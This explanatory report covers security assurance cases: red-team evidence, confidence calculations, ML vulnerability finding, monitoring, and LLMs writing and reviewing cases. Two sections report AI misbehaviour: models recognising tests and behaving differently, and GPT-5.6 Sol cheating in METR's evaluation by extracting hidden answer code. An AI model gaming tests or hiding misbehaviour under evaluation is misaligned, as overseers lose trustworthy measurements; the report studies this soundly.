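The company therefore needs to know how often its red team finds a weakness that exists. Kaur recommends a positive control, which for an LLM is a model already known to have the dangerous capability. AI laboratories often build such models, but Kaur finds that almost none report the results. For the gateway, the company could give the team several filters with planted weaknesses and count how many it defeats. That count may overstate how often the team finds real weaknesses if the planted ones are easier to find.

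How much a clean result proves depends on how often the test method defeats good filters as well as bad ones. Suppose a team's method defeats 90 per cent of bad filters but also 85 per cent of good ones, perhaps because it counts harmless variants as successful attacks. If the method fails to defeat a filter, that result gives only about 0.6 bits of evidence that the filter is good. If the method defeated only 10 per cent of good filters, the same result would give about 3.2 bits.

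The evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If approving a bad system would be a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires odds of at least 100 to 1 that the system is good. Starting from even odds, that takes about 6.6 bits of evidence, more than the better red team supplied. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, advise against making any such number a rigid pass mark. They would rather assessors use the measure to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

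A second team helps most if it uses different methods from the first. Suppose the weak team has found nothing, which leaves the probability that the claim is true at 0.61. If the claim is false, a second team with the same methods would probably miss the same weakness, say with probability 0.9, so its clean result would raise the probability only to about 0.63. If a team with different methods would miss the weakness with probability 0.6, its clean result would raise the probability to about 0.71. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that the best additional evidence would be surprising unless the claim were true.

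### Putting a number on the whole case

Managers approving a system may want one figure for the whole assurance case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors first check that the argument is sound. They then estimate the probability that each of the lowest claims is true given its evidence, and combine these estimates up through the argument to get a figure for the top claim. The product method multiplies the probabilities, while the sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (100 per cent minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 100 per cent.

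The gateway's case has three subclaims, on coverage, detection and quarantine, and a side-claim that no other route exists. If assessors are 95 per cent confident in each of these four claims, their combined confidence is about 81 per cent by the product method and 80 per cent by the sum of doubts. The assessors' confidence is separate from the 95 per cent in the top claim, which allows only for chance variation in the sample and not for mistakes in the argument.

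Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on part of the cyber inability template. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Confidence in this claim depended on seven estimates, which covered detection, revision of the safety case, shutdown and the conditions each step relied on. With illustrative estimates of 60 to 90 per cent, the product method gave about 20 per cent and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95 per cent overall, each estimate would have to be about 99.3 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be so sure of claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

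The doubts may not be independent, and the product method ignores this. The same staff and budget might be responsible for both detection and shutdown, for example, so a shortage would affect both. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 per cent gives a safe lower limit on confidence however the doubts are related, but this limit can be very pessimistic. If a single problem accounted for all the doubt about the gateway's four claims, confidence in the whole case would be 95 per cent rather than 80. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses a range of this kind when nobody knows how far failures overlap.

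Another problem is that a more thorough case can get a lower score. Every additional claim that is open to any doubt reduces the score, so an author could raise it by deleting part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the deletion would leave a gap in the logic, which assessors should notice before they calculate anything. They also allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand, although this makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

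There is also little evidence that such calculations work. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 earlier methods and found that each could give implausible results after small changes to its inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to do better because it checks soundness separately, but they had not yet tested it on those examples. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively.

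Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing human experts with 50 instances of an LLM in different expert roles. The panel gave similar estimates each time they ran it, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the instances share the same training.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give little weight to the absolute values of these figures. They would use them to compare two versions of an argument or to find where more evidence would help most. If the failure rate itself matters, they recommend stating it in the claim, as in the gateway's top claim, and arguing for it directly.

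### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This may be false for LLMs, which can often tell the two apart. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

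Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

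A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts and real prompts produced distinguishable internal signals in all six models studied. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

The confirmation measure shows how much this could matter. Take the better red team, which would overlook an unsafe model with probability 0.05. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the exercise four times in five and then behaves exactly like a safe one. The team would now find nothing with probability

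0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

The evidence from a clean result falls from 4.2 bits to about 0.3, so it raises the probability that the model is safe only from 0.5 to 0.55. A positive control would reveal the problem only if the control model also recognised the exercise.

### When the model cheats

A model can also make a test unreliable by getting the right answer in a forbidden way. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon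 depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

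How to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. A stolen answer is a failure if the claim is that the model can write software as its users intend. But breaking into the test environment is evidence against a claim that the model is unable to help with cyberattacks. A developer who counted such break-ins as failures could make the model look less dangerous, because its skill at hacking would lower its score.

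METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testers without access to OpenAI's internal systems could not tell whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

### What each view can still claim

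Supporters of the dependability perspective can make the strongest claims, provided that the system has a suitable guard. For a guard whose code engineers can check, such as the gateway's converter, a modest number of tests without a failure provides substantial evidence, as it does for an airliner, and nobody has to predict which files the attacker will choose.

With a few thousand independent tests, supporters of the AMLAS approach can claim a failure rate as low as about one in a thousand for a stated kind of input. Their records of how the team chose the data help show that the tests were independent and representative. For attacks, they can claim only that a red team with a known detection rate failed in a stated number of campaigns. That may be enough when a successful attack does limited damage, but it cannot support the gateway's top claim without a guard.

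A developer can still argue that a model lacks a capability if it falls far short on every relevant task and a model known to have the capability passes the same tasks under the same conditions. The developer also needs evidence that the weaker model performed as well as it could, since a model that detects a test may score below its ability. If the model scores near the threshold, the choice of scoring rule alone could reverse the conclusion, so the developer should argue from safeguards instead.

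## Using machine learning to gather security evidence

A red-team exercise on the gateway takes six weeks, and the company would need dozens of them to support its claim about evasion. People also review code slowly and cannot read every log. Some researchers therefore propose using machine learning as an assurance tool, meaning software that produces, selects, checks or reviews the evidence or argument in an assurance case. For example, a tool could search for flaws in the gateway's hand-written code for unpacking attachments, which the coverage claim relies on.

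### A proposal from a government workshop

The US government explored this proposal at a workshop in College Park, Maryland, in June 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Workshop*, a page from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists the two main aims as using AI to improve security and making AI itself more secure. A summary report followed in March 2020 and a more detailed one in June. Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) contains both.

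Much of the appeal was speed. According to NITRD's summary report *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), AI systems can look for anomalies in a network or vulnerabilities in code "in seconds instead of days or weeks".

The detailed report comes closest to assurance in a passage on software development. The participants expected AI to detect programming errors, check whether developers follow best practice and look for vulnerabilities. They thought AI could generate "high-assurance code" from a precise definition of a program's intended behaviour. They saw open-source software as a good place to apply "AI-based software assurance techniques", such as a system that continually proposes security patches. They also thought AI-based defences would be stronger if they produced evidence for their decisions.

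Both reports are research agendas with no measured results. They do not discuss assurance cases, so they do not explain how a tool's output would support a particular claim. This depends on when in the system's life the company uses the tool.

### Finding the requirements that concern security

Before a company can argue that a system meets its security requirements, it has to find them, often in long regulations that also cover many other subjects. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, includes a classifier that labels each requirement as related to security or not. The classifier could help support the claim that the company has identified every security requirement that applies.

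Mohamad and three colleagues trained the classifier on requirements from some projects and tested it on requirements from others. This is a more realistic test than holding back a few requirements from each project, because a new regulation has its own vocabulary. They then applied the classifier to regulatory documents. The thesis discusses misclassified provisions in those regulations as a limitation.

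Missing a security requirement matters more than selecting an irrelevant one, because a reviewer can discard irrelevant selections but won't see what the classifier missed. Suppose a regulation contains 400 requirements, of which 40 concern security, and the classifier selects 96, including 36 of the 40. A reviewer reads the 96 and discards the 60 that are irrelevant. The reviewer is spared reading the other 304, but four of those concern security and will be missing from the assurance case. Any claim that the final list is complete will therefore be false, even though the reviewer has confirmed every entry on it.

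The company can check for omissions by having someone read a random sample of what the classifier rejected. A sample of 100 would have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. Software for checking policies against the law also often needs human oversight, according to *AI for Security* (Rhode, 2023), a guide written for Britain's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

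Machine learning has produced much more quantitative evidence in the search for vulnerabilities. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Seven finalists built systems that combined LLMs with conventional program analysis. In the August 2025 final, these systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLM use.

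Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the competition's database, the teams' code and discussions with all seven teams. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, so they have an interest in the findings, but at least two experts checked each judgement about whether a patch was correct.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs written in C and Java. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, to keep the LLMs from reproducing answers from their training data. A system scored for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave when the organisers ran it. A patch had to stop the misbehaviour without breaking the program. Wrong submissions lowered a team's score, which discouraged guessing.

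DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final. The semifinal figures come from programme manager Carney's award-ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| Measure | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
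| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The slides give lower percentages for the final because they use 70 planted flaws, a total DARPA later corrected to 63. The 43 patched flaws are 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found. A successful task cost about $152 on average.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches in the week of the final. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and found that the teams had patched 12 of them. After the competition, finalists kept looking for flaws in return for prize money, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026.

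Part of the credit belongs to fuzzing, a long-used technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it fails. In laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws by fuzzing alone (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. In 15 of these cases, the task included a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. LLMs also helped when only input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF, would reach the flaw. The gateway's unpacking code handles many such formats, so an LLM could probably find flaws there that fuzzing misses.

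### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch supports the claim that the developers have removed a particular flaw and left the program's proper behaviour intact. Automatic checks can establish part of this by showing that the program still compiles, that the known malicious input no longer crashes it and that it passes its existing tests.

Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI tools write patches for the planted flaws, then asked experts to review the patches that passed all the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and 26 of the 57 from a minimal patching program. Two of the most accurate finalists did better, but 16 and 21 per cent of their submitted patches were still wrong.

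Some patches left the cause of the fault in place. For instance, when a program could get stuck in an endless loop, a tool might arbitrarily limit the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak. A passing test suite is therefore weak evidence for the second half of the claim, unless the tests cover the behaviour that the patch might have changed.

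The teams with more accurate patches tended to test them against several malicious inputs, fuzz the repaired program or have an LLM criticise the patch. These results come from models available in 2025, and newer ones may write better patches. The company would still need a person to review any patch to the unpacking code, at least until someone has measured the tool's error rate.

### Thousands of reports and too few reviewers

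In 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, as of 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them.

| Group of reports | Reviewed | Judged to be real vulnerabilities |
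|---|---|---|
| All severities, reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 1,726 (90.8%) |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) |

The groups overlap, and Anthropic itself reviewed a small number of the reports in the second row. The reviewers confirmed that 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4 per cent) were as serious as the model had rated them. The model is therefore better at finding vulnerabilities than at rating their severity.

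These rates are credible because, as Anthropic explains, the outside firms reproduce each vulnerability before they confirm it. But a confirmed report isn't necessarily new or useful, because Anthropic also counts vulnerabilities that someone else had already reported and some that the software's maintainers decide not to fix.

Anthropic extrapolates from the reviewed reports to estimate that the model has found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed reports are as good as the reviewed ones. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

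Review has become the bottleneck. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined the other 21,119 reports. Maintainers had received 1,596, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* states that 1,129 of these were sent without extra review, at the maintainers' request. Only 97 fixes had reached the software. If one of the remaining reports concerns an archive library that the gateway uses, and the report is correct, then the library has a flaw that the company's assurance case does not mention, and the gateway is no safer until someone fixes the flaw.

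### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

If a tool reports a flaw and supplies an input that triggers it, anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program on that input. This check doesn't depend on whether the tool is a learned model, how it was built or how often it is wrong. A report of no flaws can't be checked this way. It could mean that the code is sound or that the tool missed something, and the company can tell which only if it knows how often the tool misses flaws that exist.

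Mythos Preview's 91 per cent covers only the flaws that the model reported, so it does not measure how many the model missed. The rate could be the same whether the model had missed one flaw in ten or nine in ten.

Planted flaws make it possible to measure misses, because the organisers know how many there are. The finalists together missed 9 of 63, or one in seven. Suppose a tool with this miss rate searches the gateway's unpacking code and finds nothing, and the company had thought it equally likely that the code contained one exploitable flaw or none. The probability that the flaw is there falls from 50 per cent to

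(1/7) / (1/7 + 1) = 12.5 per cent.

With a miss rate of 60 per cent, it would fall only to 37.5 per cent. The value of the evidence, like that of a red team's clean result, depends on how well the searcher can find flaws that exist.

At the same miss rate, finding some flaws suggests that others remain. If the tool finds 12 flaws in the unpacking code, the best estimate is that there were 14, so two remain after the company fixes the 12. Even with good evidence that it fixed those 12, the company has good reason to doubt a claim that the code has no exploitable flaws.

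The real miss rate for the gateway could be much higher than one in seven. The competition's figure pools seven systems, and a company would probably use one. The organisers also excluded five projects that lacked a harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. Neither the finalists nor the fuzzing experiment found certain flaws behind several steps of encryption or encoding, which is a concern if the gateway opens encrypted archives.

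A tool can also find nothing because it has stopped working. The winning system failed on every task from one Java library, which contained seven planted flaws, while still sending signals that it was running. Two other systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably after one very large program filled their disks. An assurance case that cites a search that found no flaws should therefore include a record of which code the tool ran and a planted flaw as a positive control, as for a red team.

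A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one, especially for a flaw that depends on timing or on what the program did earlier. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once missed the crash and discarded valid proof. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default.

Another part of the competition shows how difficult it is to dismiss a suspected flaw. The organisers sent out 13 warnings like those produced by conventional code-checking software, of which eight were true and five false. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, endorsed a warning only if it had a matching crash. It judged just one of the 13, correctly, and its method could never have shown that a warning was false. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on an LLM's judgement and got 10 of 13 right. Thirteen warnings are too few to rank the methods, but they clearly show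 that requiring proof leaves many warnings unjudged, while judging all of them without it leads to mistakes.

### Monitoring a running system

Once the gateway is in service, the company can watch for signs that an attack has succeeded. The claim is that no unauthorised program ran on a workstation during a stated period. The evidence comes from a monitor that examines events such as logins, network connections and program starts.

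Rhode describes two main ways to build a learned monitor. A classifier learns from events that people have labelled malicious or harmless, so it works best on attacks similar to those in its training data. An anomaly detector learns what is usual and raises an alarm for anything else. It may detect a new kind of attack, but an analyst has to decide whether the event is malicious or harmless.

It is hard to predict how well either will work. Companies rarely share data about attacks, so there are few common benchmarks. Rhode adds that public data may consist mainly of attacks that other products have already identified, a bias that can also inflate the filter's test results.

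Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The monitor detects 99 per cent of malicious events and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

| Events in one day | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 998,990 | about 998,990 |
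| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the day's alarms take 84 hours, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. The company could make the monitor less sensitive. If that cut false alarms to 100 a day but reduced detection to 80 per cent, the analysts would have a manageable list but would miss about two of the ten malicious events.

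Volume also makes it harder to see connections. The detailed workshop report describes an attack on a power company in which the attacker sends a deceptive email, gets into an ordinary workstation, steals an administrator's password and finally reaches the console that controls the grid. Defenders would typically detect any one of these steps. To stop the attack, they have to recognise in time that the steps are connected, but in the example above the relevant alarms would be scattered among a thousand false ones.

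### What a quiet day shows

If the analysts check all of a day's alarms and find that every one is false, the company can be confident that the day was not like the one in the table. If 10 malicious events had occurred and the monitor had an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each, the chance of missing them all would be negligible.

There is less reason to be confident that nothing happened at all, because the monitor would miss a single malicious event one time in a hundred. It could also miss ten events together if they were steps in one intrusion that used a single new technique.

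The 99 per cent detection rate may apply only to familiar attacks. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of one malicious event on a given day. If the event would be of a familiar kind, a quiet day reduces that probability to about 0.1 per cent. If it would be of a new kind that the monitor catches only 20 per cent of the time, a quiet day reduces it only to about 8 per cent. A long run of quiet days does not help with an attack the monitor cannot detect, because such an attack produces no true alarms on any of them.

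The value of a day with no true alarms as evidence also depends on the analysts, who looked at about 1,000 alarms and dismissed them all. If tired analysts dismiss one genuine alarm in five, the combined detection rate of the monitor and analysts is about 79 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the monitor alone. The assurance case should use the combined rate, which the company can measure by inserting unannounced simulated attacks into the stream of events.

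### Updating the case from what the monitor finds

Most assurance cases rely on evidence collected before the system went into service. Monitoring allows the company to revise its case during the 90 days that the top claim covers, but only if it has decided beforehand which claim each kind of alarm affects. An infected attachment that the filter let through is evidence against the detection claim, while a single confirmed case of one that never reached the filter is enough to refute the coverage claim.

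For detection, the company has to count the malicious attachments that get through and correct for those the monitor misses. Suppose attackers send 20,000 malicious attachments in a month, and the top claim allows about 20 of them to reach an inbox. Investigations that began with alarms have confirmed 15. Tests suggest that the company learns of only 60 per cent of those that get through, because the monitor detects an attachment only after somebody opens it and some malicious programs hide well. The best estimate is therefore 15 / 0.6 = 25, which is above the limit, so the company should treat the claim as in doubt.

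An automatic update could easily make the wrong correction. Software that copied the figure of 15 into the assurance case would mark the claim as satisfied every month, and the gateway would appear safer as the monitor deteriorated. The case therefore needs a separate claim about the monitor's detection rate, with its own evidence and expiry date.

Companies may also need better records before they can automate much of this. Mohamad found deficiencies in how safety-critical organisations manage security evidence and proposed areas for automation. For instance, software could link each test result to the version of the system tested and, when the system changes, flag the claims that depend on that result.

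The monitor also changes when it is retrained. Rhode lists automatic retraining as a benefit of machine learning, because attackers change their methods faster than people can rewrite rules. But, as with the filter, the company has to measure the detection rate again after each update, using both new and recorded attacks.

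## Using language models to write and review the case

Flaw reports, alarms and test results help the company only if someone incorporates them into the assurance case, which is slow for a large system. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Writing and revising such a case can take months, and the system may change in the meantime.

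Reviewers have trouble with it too. They often have to dig the argument out of the documents before they can assess it, which safety engineers call "industrial archaeology". Some comment on the presentation instead of the reasoning. According to DARPA's *ARCOS*, a page on the agency's programme for faster software certification, the amount of evidence can overwhelm human experts and make their evaluations superficial, incomplete or unacceptably long.

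An LLM is worth trying because it can process 500 pages in minutes, and the company can run it again after every update. It may also raise doubts that the system's engineers have overlooked because they expect their design to work.

Researchers have tested LLMs on four tasks: drafting a case, filling in a ready-made pattern, proposing defeaters, and reviewing a finished case. Invented evidence in a draft is more dangerous than an invented defeater, because it can make an unsafe system look safe, while the defeater mostly wastes an engineer's time.

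### Drafting a case from documents

In 2023 and 2024, Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate safety cases. In *Trusta*, Chen, Deng and Du (2023) used ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 to break goals into sub-goals, and compared the results with 57 fragments of human-written cases from seven fields. The average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50 and 80 per cent.

Those models are long out of date, and scoring a draft by its similarity to a reference case has a basic weakness, because a draft can resemble a good case without being sound. Suppose the gateway's reference case contains the claim "The gateway sends every attachment to the filter", and an LLM writes "The gateway sends every attachment it can open to the filter." The two sentences are nearly identical, but the second would still be true if an encrypted archive reached an inbox unexamined. A sound argument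 organised by file type could also score badly against a reference organised by mail route. The reference cases may have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score could partly reflect memory.

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the few studies on security, *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*. They generated assurance cases for PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitor with sensors and a camera, made by a small company, Catalink. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets compulsory security requirements for products with digital elements. It lets Catalink assess the product's compliance itself, but Catalink must then assemble the proof, and it has no specialist staff to do so.

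The team built an agent around a Qwen3 model that ran on local machines, so no confidential document went to an outside service. For each requirement, the agent starts from a short description of the product and searches the design documents, test reports and audit records. It refines its searches as it finds more, then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence.

The agent drafted 70 cases for seven requirements, about ten for each. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86.2 per cent) referred to a source document. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that the other 49 could alert a company to gaps in its documentation, although the agent may also have failed to find the right file. They say the percentage measures traceability, not correctness. If a draft for the gateway cited a real test report that covered only three of the four mail routes, the citation would still count in full.

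They also trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to judge whether the text beneath a claim supports it. After training on the generated cases, BERT correctly judged 88 per cent of 24 pairs of statements taken from an independent auditor's records. After training on the few real audit records available, it was correct only 54 per cent of the time. The generated cases were useful as training material, but with 24 test pairs the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 97 per cent. The task may also have been fairly easy, because the unsupported pairs used in training combined a statement with an unrelated claim. It is much easier to notice that a routing review has nothing to do with quarantine than that it omits a route.

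The results were less encouraging when the manager responsible for PATROLIoT examined a sample of the predictions. In the setting with 88 per cent accuracy, this expert considered only 41.7 per cent of the sampled predictions technically correct. Because the expert is also a co-author of the paper, the team checked for bias by comparing these ratings with those of an LLM judge. The judge accepted even fewer of BERT's predictions and gave higher ratings to those of a model that the expert had rated much lower. The comparison therefore provides no reassurance about the expert's ratings, and it also gives reason to doubt the reliability of LLM judges.

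Ikhwantri and colleagues also found that meeting a higher security level requires new evidence from what a company does and builds, and that further refining the case cannot replace that evidence.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, add that it could be difficult to tell generated cases from human-written ones. A company that uses an LLM for drafting should record which parts the LLM wrote, since a reviewer may be unable to work this out later.

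### Filling in a pattern

An LLM has fewer opportunities to make mistakes when experts have already set the structure of the argument, as they have in the AMLAS patterns. For the master's thesis *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to fill in patterns for five systems, including an underwater robot, a pump that delivers painkillers, and instant-messaging software.

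Odu varied how much help the models received. Some prompts explained the field or the notation, some described the pattern in logical rules, and some included a completed example. Odu compared the output with human-written cases by exact match, overlap of word sequences and similarity of meaning, and collected ratings of how reasonable the output was.

The models could produce cases that followed a pattern, but they had trouble with some of the relationships within it and did worse than human experts. Odu therefore recommended that people and models share the work. These results come from an earlier generation of models, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

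Such relationships matter for the gateway, where a pattern might require a separate claim for each route by which mail arrives. If the LLM writes claims for only three of four routes, the result looks complete but is missing a claim. A conventional program that creates a claim for each route on a list would not skip one, so if the list already exists, the company has little reason to use an LLM for this step.

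### Proposing defeaters

LLMs are better suited to proposing defeaters, because engineers treat each defeater as a question to investigate. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) argues that an invented defeater creates false doubt, which leads to excessive caution rather than the danger of false confidence.

A useful defeater specifies what may be wrong, where in the argument the problem lies and why it matters. In Viger's example of a car's adaptive cruise control, one defeater is that the test objectives omit incorrect sensor input, which undermines a particular claim about testing. A vaguer one, that an unconsidered factor might exist somewhere, applies to every assurance case. For the gateway, "The gateway may deliver a file unscanned if the filter does not respond in time" is useful because an engineer can test it by switching off the filter.

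Viger tested the idea in two ways. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases.

| Finding | Share of defeaters |
|---|---|
| Gave concrete information on what, where and why | about 52% |
| Contained errors too serious to repair, such as complete irrelevance | about 5% |
| Added by practitioners to their assurance cases | about 32% |
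| Identified only by the LLM in the practitioner study | about 30% |
| Identified only by people in the practitioner study | about 23% |

An adoption rate of 32 per cent is high enough to be useful. If the company generated 100 defeaters for the gateway and spent ten minutes on each, it would keep about 32 of them after about 17 hours of work, which would be time well spent if one revealed a way around the filter.

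The last two rows support using people and the LLM together, since either alone would have missed a substantial share of the defeaters. Practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. The company's engineers should also make their own pass first, because they may not look far beyond the model's list if they start from it.

Adoption shows only that a practitioner considered a defeater worth recording, not that it exposed a real flaw. Viger's argument about false doubt is also limited, because a list with hundreds of weak defeaters could hide the important one, and a team that has answered every item may wrongly conclude that no serious doubt remains. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to grade such defeaters automatically, which would help with long lists but not with defeaters missing from them.

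### Reviewing a finished case

A reviewer has to find weaknesses in somebody else's argument, and the company may act on the reviewer's silence as well as on the comments. Yu and colleagues tested whether LLMs could take on this job. They took four review criteria from the GSN standard, in order of increasing difficulty:

- Argument comprehension: the reviewer can trace each claim to the evidence for it.
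- Well-formedness: the case has no circular arguments, unsupported claims or duplicate labels.
- Expressive sufficiency: each element is complete and unambiguous.
- Argument criticism and defeat: the premises together give convincing support to the conclusion, and the reviewer has looked for defeaters.

Yu and colleagues then wrote rules for each criterion using predicates, a notation borrowed from logic. "Issue" identifies the element with a problem, "Description" explains the problem, "Suggest" proposes a repair, and "Defeaters" links a defeater to the element it challenges. The rules specify what the model should look for, in what order, and how to report it. But no reasoning engine evaluates the predicates, so a false statement can still fit the required form.

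GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published cases, including a security case for instant-messaging server software. The plain prompt contained the case, a guide to GSN and one criterion. A fuller prompt added the rules as step-by-step instructions, and the fullest also included another case and a human review of it. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

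One of the researchers rated all 960 for how informative, coherent and useful they were, following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. The table gives the average over all three qualities, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Model | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
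| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The rules clearly improved the reviews, while the example made little further difference. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score but an important weakness. When it criticised arguments using the fullest prompt, its reviews were detailed and well explained (1.1 for informativeness) but much less helpful to someone trying to improve the case (3.0 for usefulness).

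The models did best on well-formedness. GPT-4.1, for example, found all five duplicated labels in the case for the painkiller pump. But companies need LLMs least for this criterion, because ordinary software can find every duplicate label, and the models usually found only some.

All four models sometimes invented problems. The pump case has two goals labelled G3, one about delivering too much of the drug and one about delivering too little. Only the first lacked supporting evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported. Other reviews referred to elements that did not exist. The models also missed some goals that the case marked as unfinished.

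Many comments were too generic to use, especially with the plain prompt. For example, a comment on the gateway might be "Provide more evidence that the filter is effective," which would apply to almost any filter and would not tell the company which test to run. The models also flagged outside documents as vague without having access to them. Giving the models access might solve that problem, and Yu and colleagues plan to try it.

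The models also scored the cases themselves from 1 to 5. They disagreed about individual cases, although their average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve were negative. A company should not use such a score to decide whether a case passes, because the result would depend heavily on which model it chose.

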